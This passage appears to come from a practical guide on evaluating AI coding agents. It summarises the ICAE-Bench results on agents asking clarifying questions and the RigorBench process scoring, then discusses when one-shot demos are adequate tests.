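A human contractor would ask questions before building a task board, so a test that allows only one message may measure guessing. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this in *ICAE-Bench*. They wrote a full requirements document for each of 480 open-source projects, then cut it down to a short, vague request. The agent can ask a simulated customer up to 16 questions, and the customer may answer only from the removed requirements. Hidden tests then compare the program's behaviour with the original project's.

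Asking questions did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of six models, passed 38.2% of the test cases, and no model passed every case on more than 13 of the 480 projects. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues also gave the models all the available answers at the start. Four of the six still did worse than with the original requirements document, so they lacked information but also had trouble turning scattered answers into a working program.

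When GLM-5.1 received example cases as files it could run, instead of having to ask for them, its pass rate on the smaller projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. Raising the limit on questions from 16 to 24 lowered the pass rate slightly. For the task board, this suggests that the manager should let the model ask questions, write the answers into one document, and supply a few examples the model can run, while keeping other tests hidden.

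*ICAE-Bench* is harsher than most real projects in that the customer never sees a draft. The models it tested are also a generation old. The choice of harness mattered more here than in Liu and Han's repair tasks. All six models scored lower in OpenHands than in Claude Code, by up to 21.8 points, and GPT-5.5 fell from first place to second.

### Judging how the agent worked

An agent that plans, tests and recovers sensibly from errors might be a safer choice than one that reaches the same result by trial and error. *RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) tries to measure this by scoring an agent's record of its work on seven points, including whether it planned, whether it tested its code, how it recovered from errors and whether it admitted that a task was impossible.

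Madiraju and Madiraju compared four harnesses with the same model on 100 tasks. Their own harness, Agent-Rigor, scored highest on both process (0.53, against 0.40 for a basic harness) and results (0.83 against 0.64). They disclose the conflict of interest and acknowledge that the process score favours their harness by design, since Agent-Rigor makes the agent write a plan and plans earn points on the benchmark. Within a single harness, the process score was almost unrelated to whether a task succeeded (a correlation of 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the basic harness). The manager can use the agent's record to find faults, such as tests the agent never ran, but a tidy plan should barely raise her estimate.

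### When a one-shot demo is the right test

Sometimes the first version is all anyone needs. Someone who wants a script to rename 300 holiday photos can copy the folder, run the script and check the result. It doesn't matter whether the model could maintain the script for five years. The copy does matter, because even a script used only once can permanently damage the files.

One-shot demos can also serve as early design sketches. A manager who can't decide between a calendar and a board with columns can ask the model for both and show them to her staff. She will learn which layout they prefer even if neither version can save data.

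One-shot demos are also the right way to compare first drafts when a team plans to finish a model's draft itself. The comparison should use several requests from the team's own work, give every model the same prompts and budget, and have each model build each request more than once. The judges should not know which model made each draft. If finishing the code is the team's slowest step, they should also measure how long it takes to finish each draft, since the most attractive one may need the most work.

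People often keep using tools and sketches beyond their original purpose. If one person makes a task board for a weekend and a colleague later starts keeping client deadlines on it, that is the time to test what happens after a restart and who can read the cards.
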